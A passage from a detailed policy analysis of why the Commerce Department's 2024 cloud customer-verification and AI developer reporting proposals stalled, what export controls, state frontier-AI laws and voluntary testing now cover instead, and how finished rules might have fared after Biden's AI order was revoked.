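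Political support also helped the car rule. When Trump took office, he let agencies delay rules that were not yet in effect, and Shenai and colleagues thought this put the car rule in doubt. But he also told Commerce to consider expanding controls of this kind, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Issues Final Rule to Address Connected Vehicle National Security Concerns*. The rule is still in force. In June 2026, Ford and other carmakers were asking Commerce for permission to keep selling some existing models, including the China-built Lincoln Nautilus, according to AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026). On 1 December, *This government rule is the reason several foreign-made EVs are banned* (Bea, 2026) described the rule as still keeping models off the American market. By 4 December, lawmakers of both parties had agreed on a bill to ban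 vehicles and connected technology linked to China, with the first bans due in January 2027, according to *US lawmakers agree to ban vehicles tied to China and foreign adversaries* (Vimal, 2026).

### Two quiet years on the cloud rule

The longest gap ran from September 2021 to August 2023. Commerce received only 21 comments on the advance notice, so public comments cannot explain it. Little is publicly known about what the department did in that period, but a few documents offer clues.

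One plausible reason for the delay is that the responsible office was new. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in its announcement of the cloud proposal that the technology program became one of its missions in 2022, after the advance notice had gone out. Cleary Gottlieb's *Proposed Rulemaking by U.S. Department of Commerce Introduces New Obligations* (2024) still called the office "newly-created" that February. An office writes rules slowly while it is hiring staff and moving between parts of a department. This could account for some of the 691 days, though no document shows how many.

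The government's public planning lists also suggest that the cloud rule was a low priority. Twice a year, agencies list the rules they are working on in the Unified Agenda, which generally covers actions they expect to take within 12 months. Chemical Facility Security News could not find the cloud rule in the spring 2021 edition, or in the one for spring 2023, a few months before BIS sent its draft to the White House. This does not prove the rule was a low priority, since agencies may leave out rules on military or foreign affairs (Regulatory Information Service Center, *Introduction to the Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions*, 2024). BIS did list the rule in fall 2023.

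That fall entry describes a rule to carry out three sections of the 2021 order and does not mention AI. The draft had been at the White House for 75 days when Biden signed the 2023 order, so BIS apparently added the AI section during the remaining 81 days of the review. That would explain why the identity checks were so detailed while the AI section failed to define the models it covered.

Waiting for the AI provisions may explain the long White House review of the identity rule. Executive Order 12866 normally allows 90 days, which would have ended in mid-November 2023, though the agency can ask for more. The wait probably delayed the rule by about two months. That is short compared with the 925 days by which the proposal missed Trump's deadline, and Biden's new deadline may well have got the proposal out of the White House sooner.

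### After the comments closed

In February 2024 Skadden predicted that BIS would need "significant additional time" to consider comments on the cloud proposal, and did not expect a final rule for at least several months (Skadden's *Know Your Cloud Customer* (2024)). BIS received 522 comments, with objections to the rule's basic design, including which services it covered and whether identity checks would work at all. That gave BIS a lot to answer, because ignoring a serious objection would give opponents an easy argument in court.

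The missing definition was one of these problems. Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers* notes that BIS was asking for comments on the technical conditions for AI models. But only the AI section depended on those conditions, so the missing definition was a poor reason to delay the other ten sections when BIS could fix or drop that one.

There is no public sign that BIS ever wrote a final version. The White House would have had to review one, but the latest post Chemical Facility Security News filed under the 2021 order is about the clearance of the proposal in January 2024. Digital Policy Alert's online tracker, *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, shows no step after comments closed on 29 April. If BIS never sent a final rule for review, the White House did not block it, whatever its effect on the proposal.

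The reporting rule did not have these problems, but BIS proposed it too late to finish it by January 2025. It had a numerical threshold and would have affected few companies, and BIS could have addressed most of the complaints with modest changes.

### Why did the reporting proposal take so long?

BIS used the survey to meet Biden's 90-day deadline for reports, which removed the pressure to write a rule. The White House could say that developers were already reporting, and the order set no later deadline for the rule.

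BIS then took 229 days to publish the proposal, which came out on 11 September. This was on schedule. Fenwick's *Access Control and Emerging Tech Remain Top Priorities in BIS Regulatory Agenda* (2024) shows that in the spring 2024 Unified Agenda, released in July, BIS planned to publish in late summer or early fall. But that schedule left too little time to finish the rule, since comments would close less than a month before a presidential election.

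BIS staff could have drafted most of the reporting rule in February 2024, while companies were still filling in the survey. The proposal's binding text is one new section of a few pages. Its topics and thresholds come almost entirely from Biden's order, and it shows little trace of anything BIS may have learned from the survey. BIS may still have waited for the answers, since it called the survey a pilot and so had reason to read them before settling the rule.

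BIS could perhaps have skipped the proposal and issued an interim final rule, but that requires urgency. BIS would have had a hard time arguing that the rule was urgent in the summer of 2024, because it already had one set of survey answers and could send another survey at any time.

### More urgent work

BIS is best known for export controls, and in 2024 it was writing them quickly. By the end of the year, it had 37 rules at the final stage in the fall 2024 Unified Agenda, according to the highlights in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024). The list included both AI rules, controls on chips, laboratory equipment and spacecraft, and new sanctions on Russia and Belarus. Some of the 37 were only corrections, but others were very long. ArentFox Schiff's *Taking Stock* describes "mind-bending, hundreds-of-pages-long" rules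 issued near the end of Biden's term, "sometimes more than one per day".

The clearest evidence of BIS's priorities is the Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for the fiscal year that began in October 2024. It lists BIS's four most important upcoming actions, starting with the connected-vehicles rule. The other three are controls on machines that make peptides, on exports to foreign military and intelligence users, and on exports to foreign security forces. Neither AI rule is on the list, although Biden's order was less than a year old when the fiscal year began.

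Being on the list did not guarantee that a rule would be finished, either. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025), the next edition of the Unified Agenda still had the rule on military and intelligence users at the final rule stage. The chip controls of October 2023 were at the same stage, although Fenwick reported that BIS had meant to finalize them in the summer and fall of 2024. BIS could leave the chip controls unfinished because it had issued them as interim final rules, which companies already had to obey.

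Most of BIS's export controls can take effect without a proposed rule, although the Department of Commerce says in its regulatory plan that the bureau often invites comments "even when not legally required to do so". The two AI rules rested on other laws and on orders that called for public comment or began with a survey, so they had to go through the slower process of proposal and comment. When a bureau has more work than it can handle, a rule that needs two rounds of review and a written answer to hundreds of comments is easy to put off.

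The evidence of a staff shortage is weaker. In its budget request for 2026, BIS (2025) told Congress that with the new money it would "finally have the resources necessary" for its work. That implies it had lacked them before, but agencies often write something similar when asking for money, and the request came from the next administration, which had also given BIS many tariff investigations. BIS did have enough staff to finish the rule it most wanted, on worldwide exports of AI chips. It sent that rule to other agencies for review in early December 2024 and issued it on 15 January, as Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* records.

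A rule at the "final rule stage" is not necessarily nearly done. Officially, the label means only that the agency's next planned step is a final rule or some other final action, and the agenda's dates and schedules are not binding. The connected-vehicles rule was at the *proposed* stage in the fall 2024 edition but was finished before either AI rule. BIS still had the reporting rule at the final stage in the spring 2025 edition, months after Trump had revoked the order that called for it. The fall 2024 listing does show that BIS had not formally given up on either rule, since it had not moved them to the category for rules on which it expected no action within a year.

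### Did the Supreme Court make BIS cautious?

Since 1984, courts had generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. On 28 June 2024 the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. This raised the risk of losing in court for agencies that used old laws for new purposes, including BIS, which was using a Korean War law to question AI developers.

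The timing does not fit this explanation well. BIS published the reporting proposal 75 days after the decision, and it both proposed and finished the connected-vehicles rule after the decision. The justices also accepted that Congress can expressly leave a matter to an agency's discretion. Section 705 comes close to doing that with the words "in his discretion", which BIS quoted in the Federal Register.

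The ruling explains the delay slightly better for the cloud rule, because BIS was working through the comments when the court ruled. Lawyers might well have wanted to recheck a draft that left the key definition to a later interpretive rule. However, the emergency-powers act gives a president wide authority over foreign dealings, and commenters had raised the problem with the interpretive rule two months before the ruling.

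### The election and the Congressional Review Act

Comments on the reporting proposal closed 25 days before the election of 5 November 2024. Trump and the Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's AI order, the rule's legal basis. Trump's victory left BIS 76 days to finish the rule before he took office, and BIS also had to consult other departments on the technical conditions. Officials who would soon leave or have new superiors had little reason to spend those weeks on the rule.

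This explains less about the cloud rule. Most of that draft carried out Trump's own 2021 order, so BIS could have expected his administration to favor the identity checks. But the delay has continued since he returned to office, and neither administration seems to have wanted the rule very much. The 2021 order remains in place, yet the cloud rule is not among the three BIS priorities in the Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal 2026.

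Congress could also have canceled a final rule by joint resolution under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which requires agencies to send each final rule to both houses. Senators cannot filibuster the resolution, so a simple majority is enough, but the president has to sign it unless Congress overrides a veto. Presidents rarely agree to cancel rules their own officials wrote, so Congress mainly uses the act after the White House has changed parties. A new Congress can cancel rules that agencies submitted during roughly the last 60 working days of the previous session. In 2017, Republicans canceled more than a dozen Obama-era rules this way.

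Nobody knows the cutoff date in advance, because it depends on how many days Congress sits. In the spring of 2024, agencies worked with estimates as early as late May, but the date turned out to be in mid-August. The cloud rule would have met the cutoff only if BIS had finished it within about three and a half months of comments closing. BIS did not publish the reporting proposal until September. At the speed of the car rule, it would have had to propose the reporting rule by the end of April 2024, three months after the survey, to finish it in time.

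The act also delays "major" rules, chiefly those with a yearly effect on the economy of $100 million or more, for at least 60 days after publication. The White House's regulatory office decides which rules are major. BIS's highest estimate for the cloud rule was $171.7 million a year, so a final rule might well have counted as major. BIS would then have had to publish it by 21 November 2024 for it to take effect before the inauguration.

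If Congress cancels a rule, the agency may not issue it again in "substantially the same" form unless Congress passes a law allowing it. An official who wanted regular reports from AI developers could reasonably have preferred an unfinished proposal, which a later president could revive, to a final rule that Congress might cancel. No document shows that anyone at BIS reasoned this way.

BIS published other late rules despite the risk that Congress would cancel them. The car and chip rules came out in Biden's last week. But both dealt with foreign threats, and few Republicans wanted to be seen helping Chinese carmakers. The reporting rule would have asked American companies for information under a law that Senator Cruz and Representative Obernolte had already accused the department of misusing, and by January 2025 their party controlled both houses.

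## Which rules do this work now?

No federal regulation now does what either draft would have done, so American cloud companies don't have to verify their foreign customers or report the models those customers train. American developers and cluster owners don't have to tell the Commerce Department what they are building. Export controls, state laws and a voluntary federal framework cover some of the same activities. The most important of these is a BIS rule on renting AI chips abroad, which has been in force only since 19 November 2026.

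### What the revocation ended

Trump's order of 20 January 2025 canceled Biden's instructions to officials, including all of section 4.2. It did not remove any duties from companies, because neither draft rule was binding and the survey was a one-time request. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, Trump told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his own AI policy.

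The statutes did not change. The Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the reporting proposal, cites three sources in its authority line: the Defense Production Act, President Obama's 2012 order delegating powers under that act, and Biden's order. Only Biden's order is no longer in force. BIS could in principle have deleted that citation and finished the rule.

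Trump has not revoked the 2021 cloud order, which is separate from Biden's order. It depends on the national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, which a president must renew every year. Trump renewed the emergency in March 2025, and there is no sign that he has let it lapse since. But in January 2024 Commerce issued the proposal that the cloud order required, so the order no longer obliges the department to do anything. The proposal's section on AI training has weaker legal support because it carried out Biden's order, and it would need a new instruction from the president or another legal basis.

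BIS seems not to have formally withdrawn either draft. The reporting rule was still on the government's planning list in September 2025, at the final stage. Export Compliance Daily's highlights of that edition omitted the cloud rule, which its previous highlights had included. BIS may have moved the rule to the list of long-term projects. A similarly named entry, on "Cloud Computing Products and Services", belongs to the program that restricts foreign technology in American networks, so it presumably concerns foreign suppliers, not foreign customers.

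Two lists that might have recorded a withdrawal do not mention either draft. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket* lists two withdrawn BIS proposals, one on crime-control items and one on how export rules group countries. The government's *Regulatory Reform Report* covers deregulatory actions agencies completed in fiscal 2025, and its only BIS entry is about firearms licenses. This suggests that neither draft was withdrawn but doesn't prove it, because an agency can drop a draft without announcing it in either place.

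The distinction hardly matters to companies, since a dormant proposal doesn't bind anyone. It matters a little to BIS, which could finish a pending rule without publishing a new draft. After two years, though, a court might well question whether the 2024 comments were still a sound basis for the rule.

There is no public evidence that BIS sent developers another survey after the revocation of Biden's order. It still could, because its survey power and clearance outlasted the order. The answers it has from January 2024 are now nearly three years old.

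### Verifying foreign cloud customers

American cloud providers still choose what checks to make when a foreigner opens an account. They may not deal with people under US sanctions, which gives them a reason to screen names, but no rule specifies what information they must collect or how long they must keep it. Trump's 2021 order targeted ordinary hackers with stolen cards, but their position is the same as before the order.

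The closest thing to a mandatory customer check applies outside the United States and only to advanced chips. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026), companies can apply for licenses to ship certain AI chips to China and Macau. One condition is that the recipient uses "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. The applicant must also list remote users located in, or with a parent company headquartered in, any of eight places, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States.

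The cloud proposal would have required American providers to check everyone who rented their machines. Here the foreign buyer of the chips must check the people who use them as a condition of its license, so a buyer who doesn't need a license doesn't take on that duty.

### Foreign training runs: the May 2025 guidance

For most of the past two decades, US export controls did not apply to renting a computer. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this to a January 2009 BIS advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. Although shipping a chip to Shanghai was an export, letting someone in Shanghai remotely use the same chip located in another country was not, provided the customer did not receive any controlled software or technology.

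This mattered more as BIS tightened the controls on chips. Whether a buyer needs a license depends on where it is headquartered as well as where it is located, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia needs a license for advanced chips just as its parent does. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) describes guidance in which BIS repeated this point. But the subsidiary could still rent the chips from a Malaysian company.

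BIS's first step against such rentals was a policy statement on 13 May 2025. According to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the statement relies on the "catch-all" controls in Part 744 of the export regulations. These can require a license for items that normally need none if the exporter knows they will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS warned that the controls could apply to a company that supplied chips to a foreign cloud provider, knowing the provider would use them to train a model for a Chinese customer for either purpose. They could also apply to Americans who helped with the training.

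The guidance covers training of any size, but it depends on what the supplier knows about the finished model's purpose. A chip dealer rarely knows that, and a general model has many purposes. The guidance also creates no reporting requirement. A company that suspects a customer can apply for a license or turn the customer away, and if it turns the customer away, BIS may never hear about it.

### Foreign training runs: the November 2026 rule

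The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went much further with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that bound companies from the day of publication. BIS issued the rule, but according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and the rule was "written by" them. (The government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", following an executive order.) The rule's stated aim is to stop companies from getting around the chip controls through data centers in third countries.

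The rule adds a section, 744.24, to the export regulations. Anyone who exports advanced AI chips, re-exports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country needs a license if they know that:

- the chips will be used in a data center that gives a customer direct or indirect access to computing power;
- the customer, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China;
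- the volume of computing power is "significant".

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS calculates a chip's total processing performance by multiplying the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or about 300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At $2 per chip-hour, renting 760 H100s would cost about $1.1 million a month.

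That threshold, about 760 H100s, is low compared with the 2024 drafts. The reporting proposal would have covered clusters of about 100,000 H100s, some 130 times as many. Running at a third of their peak speed, 760 H100s would perform about 2 × 10^24 operations in three months, and would need more than 12 years to reach the 10^26 in Biden's order. BIS also did not limit the rule to training, because it wants to keep Chinese companies from running advanced models on such machines as well.

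The supplier needs to know who the customer is, where the customer's parent is based and how much computing is involved, but no longer has to know what the model is for. Export law's definition of "knowledge", which BIS had borrowed for its cloud proposal, is broad enough that a supplier who avoids asking can still be liable. BIS says that data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters must perform "robust due diligence" on customers, including checking for any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries.

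The duty to get a license continues after the sale. If a data center in Thailand buys chips for local customers and a year later begins renting 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer, whoever makes the transfer, such as the data center's owner or operator, then needs a license. The requirement also covers foreign-made equipment containing American chips, because the usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American content does not apply.

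Data centers that already had such customers on 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". BIS will review applications case by case. Morrison Foerster's lawyers say some of BIS's statements about the legality of past rentals are contestable. Operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions have an interest in disputing those statements. Comments are due by 19 January.

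### Exclusions and ways around the rule

BIS excluded commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses products for an online shop or videos for a social media feed, because it considered them less of a threat. The exemption is large, since big Chinese internet companies run these systems at enormous scale. It may also be difficult to police, because the same chips can rank videos and later train a language model, and the data center operator would need some way to tell which they were doing.

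Another problem is that the chip threshold applies to one data center or to "linked" ones, meaning sites on a network that share resources and balance work as a single system. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centers would have 7,000 chips and stay below the threshold at every site. It would struggle to train one large model on them, because training needs fast connections between machines. But it could quite easily split up the work of serving a finished model to users, which doesn't need those connections.

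BIS refers in one place to computing supplied to "companies" and in another to computing supplied to "an entity". If each customer counts separately, three Chinese firms with 300 H100s apiece in one building are all exempt. If the operator has to add their chips together, it needs a license. Morrison Foerster's lawyers list the threshold and how to count toward it among the main points on which companies should comment.

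A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. BIS also warned that it may impose import restrictions or tighter export rules on countries that tolerate evasion.

### How a license differs from a customer check

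The November rule and the cloud proposal both make companies find out who is renting their machines. The cloud proposal would have required providers to keep records and report large training runs, but the sale and the training could still have gone ahead. The November rule requires the supplier to ask for permission, which BIS can refuse.

A license therefore gives the government more control than a report does, but not necessarily more information. BIS learns about a deal only if someone applies. An operator who turns away Chinese customers, or keeps each of them below the threshold, has nothing to file. The reports under the cloud proposal would have described the training run, while a chip license application mainly describes the chips and their users.

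The rules also apply to different machines. A license requirement applies to exports, and a chip that goes from an American supplier to a data center in Virginia is not exported. According to Wiley's lawyers, the rule "does not, on its face, entirely upend" BIS's old position on cloud access, though it narrows that position considerably. The table shows how the two rules would apply to hypothetical cases, assuming that the cloud proposal had become final with a threshold of 10^26 operations.

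| Case | 2024 cloud proposal | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| A French developer rents 100,000 H100s in Virginia to train a large model | Identity check and a report to BIS | Nothing |
| A Chinese developer rents the same machines | Identity check and a report to BIS | Apparently nothing, because nobody exports the chips |
| A Chinese developer rents 2,000 H100s from a Malaysian company's data center in Malaysia | Nothing, unless the Malaysian company resells an American provider's service | License |
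| A Chinese online shop rents the same 2,000 to recommend products | Nothing, with the same exception | Exempt |
| A Russian hacker rents one small server in Virginia | Identity check | Nothing |

The second row is the oddest result, because the government now restricts what a Chinese developer can rent in Malaysia but would not require a large rental in the United States to be reported to BIS. The May 2025 guidance could still make an American provider's help unlawful if the provider knew that the model was for military intelligence. A big provider would probably be reluctant to take such a customer because of the political risk, but it would be making that decision on its own. The January 2024 draft was supposed to let the government see this kind of deal.

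### What developers report now

The federal government relies on cooperation. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), so outsiders do not know how many models officials have examined or what officials look for.

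Access to a finished model is in one way better than the reports BIS proposed, because officials can run their own tests instead of reading the developer's account of its tests. But access comes only shortly before release, while BIS would have heard about a planned training run months before it began. As far as is known, the framework also gives the government no regular information on the company's security or on models it uses only internally.

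"Voluntary" also needs some qualification. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which it uses to tell a single company that it needs an export license for a particular item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter covered the company's Mythos and Fable models and applied to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lawfare reports that Anthropic had to withdraw the two models until 1 July, and that OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

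According to Mayer Brown's account of press reports, the letter came after another American company raised concerns with senior officials about what researchers had found. A reporting rule might have given the government the same information directly from the developer instead of through a tip, but with quarterly notices and 30 days for answers, it might also have been too slow. The letter bound only Anthropic. BIS's one general export category for model weights came from the AI Diffusion Rule, Biden's worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. BIS never enforced that scheme, and the November rule deleted the category.

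### State laws

The only binding American laws that make developers report regularly on their most advanced models come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. As enacted, it uses the same figure as the reporting proposal, 10^26 operations, but counts later fine-tuning of a model together with the original run. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must:

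- publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, with a summary of their risk assessments;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule;
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

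A violation can cost up to $1 million. The quarterly summaries are the closest remaining equivalent to BIS's quarterly reports, and they also cover the risk from models that a company has not released, which BIS did not single out. But they go to a state emergency office, which has no responsibility for the defense industry.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's law. The New York act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the developers. Illinois enacted an Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026, according to KPMG's *Regulatory Recap* (2026).

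These laws focus on how a company manages risk and what goes wrong, whereas BIS wanted to know what a company was about to build. If a California developer trained a model from 1 August to 31 October 2026 and released it in December, BIS would have known about the run by 15 April under the reporting proposal. Under California's law, the developer would not have to notify the state of the run, and the public would get a report on the model in December, eight months later. That report would also leave out whatever the developer considered a trade secret or a security risk, which BIS could have asked for in confidence.

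The EU's AI Act requires American developers that sell in Europe to give this kind of advance notice. They must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has used, or will use, more than 10^25 operations in training, a tenth of the threshold in the reporting proposal.

### Who reports the clusters?

No rule requires anyone to report an AI cluster in the United States to BIS because of its size. State laws on frontier models regulate developers, so they don't cover a company that rents out chips but doesn't train models. The January 2024 survey also missed such companies. Public information about the largest sites comes mainly from company announcements, building and power permits, and estimates by researchers such as Epoch AI.

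Officials can read the same permits, and a site that draws as much power as a city is hard to hide. But permits do not show how many chips are inside, how fast the links between them are or who is using them, and BIS would have needed that information to apply its own threshold.

The government now has better information about advanced chips abroad. License applications identify buyers and destinations, and exporters must file reports when they use the exemption for American-owned companies in the five newly restricted countries. An American company could therefore have to supply details to ship chips to Malaysia, but none about a cluster ten times as large in Texas.

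### Bills in Congress

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals in Congress: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create an AI regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None was law as of 4 December 2026.

| Task | 2024 proposal | What applies in December 2026 | Gap |
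|---|---|---|---|
| Verify foreign cloud customers | Identity checks by every US provider and its foreign resellers, with records kept for two years | Know-your-customer conditions on some chip licenses; due diligence on companies from arms-embargoed countries that rent advanced chips abroad | No required identity check for ordinary accounts or for machines in the United States |
| Learn of foreign training runs | Report within 15 days on any foreign person training a large model on a US provider's machines | May 2025 guidance on military and weapons uses; license for renting more than about 760 H100s abroad to companies from arms-embargoed countries | No reports on training in the United States, or on customers from other countries |
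| Learn of developers' plans, tests and security | Quarterly notices to BIS and answers to its questions | Voluntary access to models before release; California's law, with New York's to follow in January 2027 | No mandatory federal report and no advance notice of training |
| Learn of large computing clusters | Quarterly notices from any US owner above 10^20 operations per second | Export licenses and reports for chips sent abroad | No reports on clusters in the United States |

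## Would finished rules have lasted, and does the delay show that the 2023 order was too weak?

Biden's reporting system ended with nothing permanent in its place, and many readers will blame the order that set it up. The case against the order runs as follows:

1. The order's strongest duties on developers of advanced models and on cloud providers depended on the Commerce Department.
2. Nearly 15 months after Biden signed it, Commerce had no final rule.
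3. The duties therefore rested on one survey and on an order that the next president could end with a signature.
4. So the order was too weak.

The charge of weakness appears in Eiras and colleagues' *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024), written in May 2024, eight months before the revocation. The paper called the order "soft law" that mostly gave up enforceable regulation in return for voluntary promises from companies, unlike the hard restrictions in the EU's AI Act. The point about the signature fits Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025), which reported that Trump's action immediately halted key safety and transparency requirements. Bullock explained in October 2024 that a final rule mattered because it would carry penalties, whereas voluntary commitments let companies share only what they want, when they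 want. He also warned that the next administration might scrap the proposal.

Eiras and colleagues criticized what the order required, while the numbered argument is mostly about how long those requirements could last. The delay is evidence only about the second issue. Even if BIS had finished both rules within a month, the order would still have required developers only to give the government information, and they could have released any model they liked.

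### Testing the premises

The claim about Commerce is correct. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), in a version updated after the order was revoked, describes the steps on national security risks from frontier models as the order's most expansive. The ones that put duties on developers and cloud providers are in section 4.2 of the order, where Biden instructed the Secretary of Commerce to act.

Commerce had no final rule, but Biden had never set a date for one. BIS fell short of his order in one respect, because it sent a single survey and Biden had wanted reports "on an ongoing basis". Otherwise the delay was within the order's terms. Biden could easily have included a deadline for the final rules, though Commerce's record with Trump's 2021 deadline suggests that it might not have been enough.

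The third premise is about half right. The survey was compulsory for the selected developers, so "voluntary" is the wrong word. Trump's signature ended the instruction to keep surveying companies. It did not release any company from a standing duty, and BIS could still have sent a second survey the next morning. Ending the instruction was still a large loss, because no company had to report anything until BIS asked again.

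These premises support a critic's conclusion only if finished rules would have held up better than a survey, which depends on what would have happened to the rules after 20 January 2025.

### If BIS had finished both rules in December 2024

Suppose BIS had published both final rules on 2 December 2024, kept the dates and periods in the drafts, and put the reporting rule into effect on 1 January.

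Developers' first notices would have been due on 15 January, five days before the inauguration, and would have covered their plans up to 15 July. xAI, which released Grok-3 in February, would presumably have sent one. But companies would have given test results and security details only in their answers to BIS's questions, and even if BIS had sent those questions the same day, the answers would not have been due until 14 February. Biden's officials would therefore have learned little beyond who was planning a very large training run.

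Trump's appointees could then have made the rule largely ineffective without repealing it. Under the Federal Register draft, a company has to answer questions only after BIS sends them. If BIS had sent none, companies would only have had to email it every three months. BIS would have been ignoring its own regulation, which says that it "will" send questions, but probably no one would have sued to make it do so.

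The cloud rule would have been further from being in operation. In its cloud proposal, BIS expected to require compliance within one year of publication, so providers might not have had to check any customers until 2 December 2025. BIS was considering this adjustment period for "some provisions", so it could have required reports on foreign AI training sooner. But if the White House had classed the rule as major, no part of it could have taken effect before 31 January 2025. Trump let agencies postpone rules that were not yet in effect when he took office.

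| | Reporting rule | Cloud rule |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed publication | 2 December 2024 | 2 December 2024 |
| First duty on companies | Notices on 15 January 2025 | Identity checks by 2 December 2025 |
| First detailed information for BIS | 14 February 2025 at the earliest | Reports on foreign training, on a date BIS had not set |
| First ban on a foreign customer or country | Not part of the rule | 31 May 2025 at the earliest, under the 2021 cloud order |
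| Authority left after Trump revoked Biden's order | Defense Production Act and Obama's 2012 delegation | 2021 cloud order for identity checks, doubtful for AI training reports |
| Repeal by Congress | Simple majorities and the president's signature | The same |
| Repeal by BIS | A new rule, normally after at least 30 days of comment | A new rule, probably after comment |

Revoking the order would not have repealed either regulation. A finished reporting rule would have been a high priority in the review Trump ordered three days later, which expressly covered "regulations", according to DLA Piper's *White House AI executive order sets its sights on free market innovation* (2025). But the rule would have stayed binding until BIS changed it, because the Defense Production Act still supported it.

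The AI section of the cloud rule would have been more vulnerable, because its authority came from Biden's order. Once that order was revoked, a provider could have argued that BIS no longer had the delegated power. Revocation alone might therefore have disabled this section even in a final rule, which is more than the critics claim.

The new Republican majorities in Congress could have canceled either rule without facing a filibuster if BIS had finished it in December 2024, because that was after the Congressional Review Act cutoff. They would have had an ally against the cloud rule in the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, which had told BIS that the draft had "fatal flaws". But canceling that rule would have meant voting down one written mostly on Trump's instructions, a protection the reporting rule lacked. Canceling the reporting rule would also have barred BIS from issuing a similar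 one under a later president without a new law.

If Congress had left the rules alone, BIS would have had to repeal them itself, as it recently did with Biden's export licensing requirements for firearms. According to Thompson Hine's *BIS Rescinds Previous Firearms Interim Final Rule* (2025), BIS withdrew those requirements in a final rule on 30 September 2025, 253 days after Trump took office, and presented the withdrawal as a response to public comments. At that pace, developers would have owed three notices under the reporting rule before repeal, in January, April and July 2025. In November 2025, BIS also published a final rule just to suspend its restrictions on companies affiliated with blacklisted firms for one year (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

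### The AI Diffusion Rule

The closest real case to the counterfactual of finished rules is the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", the most ambitious AI rule BIS completed under Biden. BIS did not take the formal route. It published the framework as an interim final rule on 15 January 2025, effective two days earlier, and gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it.

The AI Diffusion Rule required a license to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. As Steptoe summarizes it, BIS sorted countries into three groups by risk: 19 could buy the chips almost freely, 25 under embargo could buy almost none, and the rest could buy up to a limit. BIS also imposed the first export controls on AI model weights. Several large American technology firms publicly attacked the rule, while other AI companies supported it.

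On 13 May 2025, two days before the AI Diffusion Rule's compliance date, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told BIS's enforcement staff not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). BIS criticized the rule as "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* reported that the department planned to issue a formal notice "shortly".

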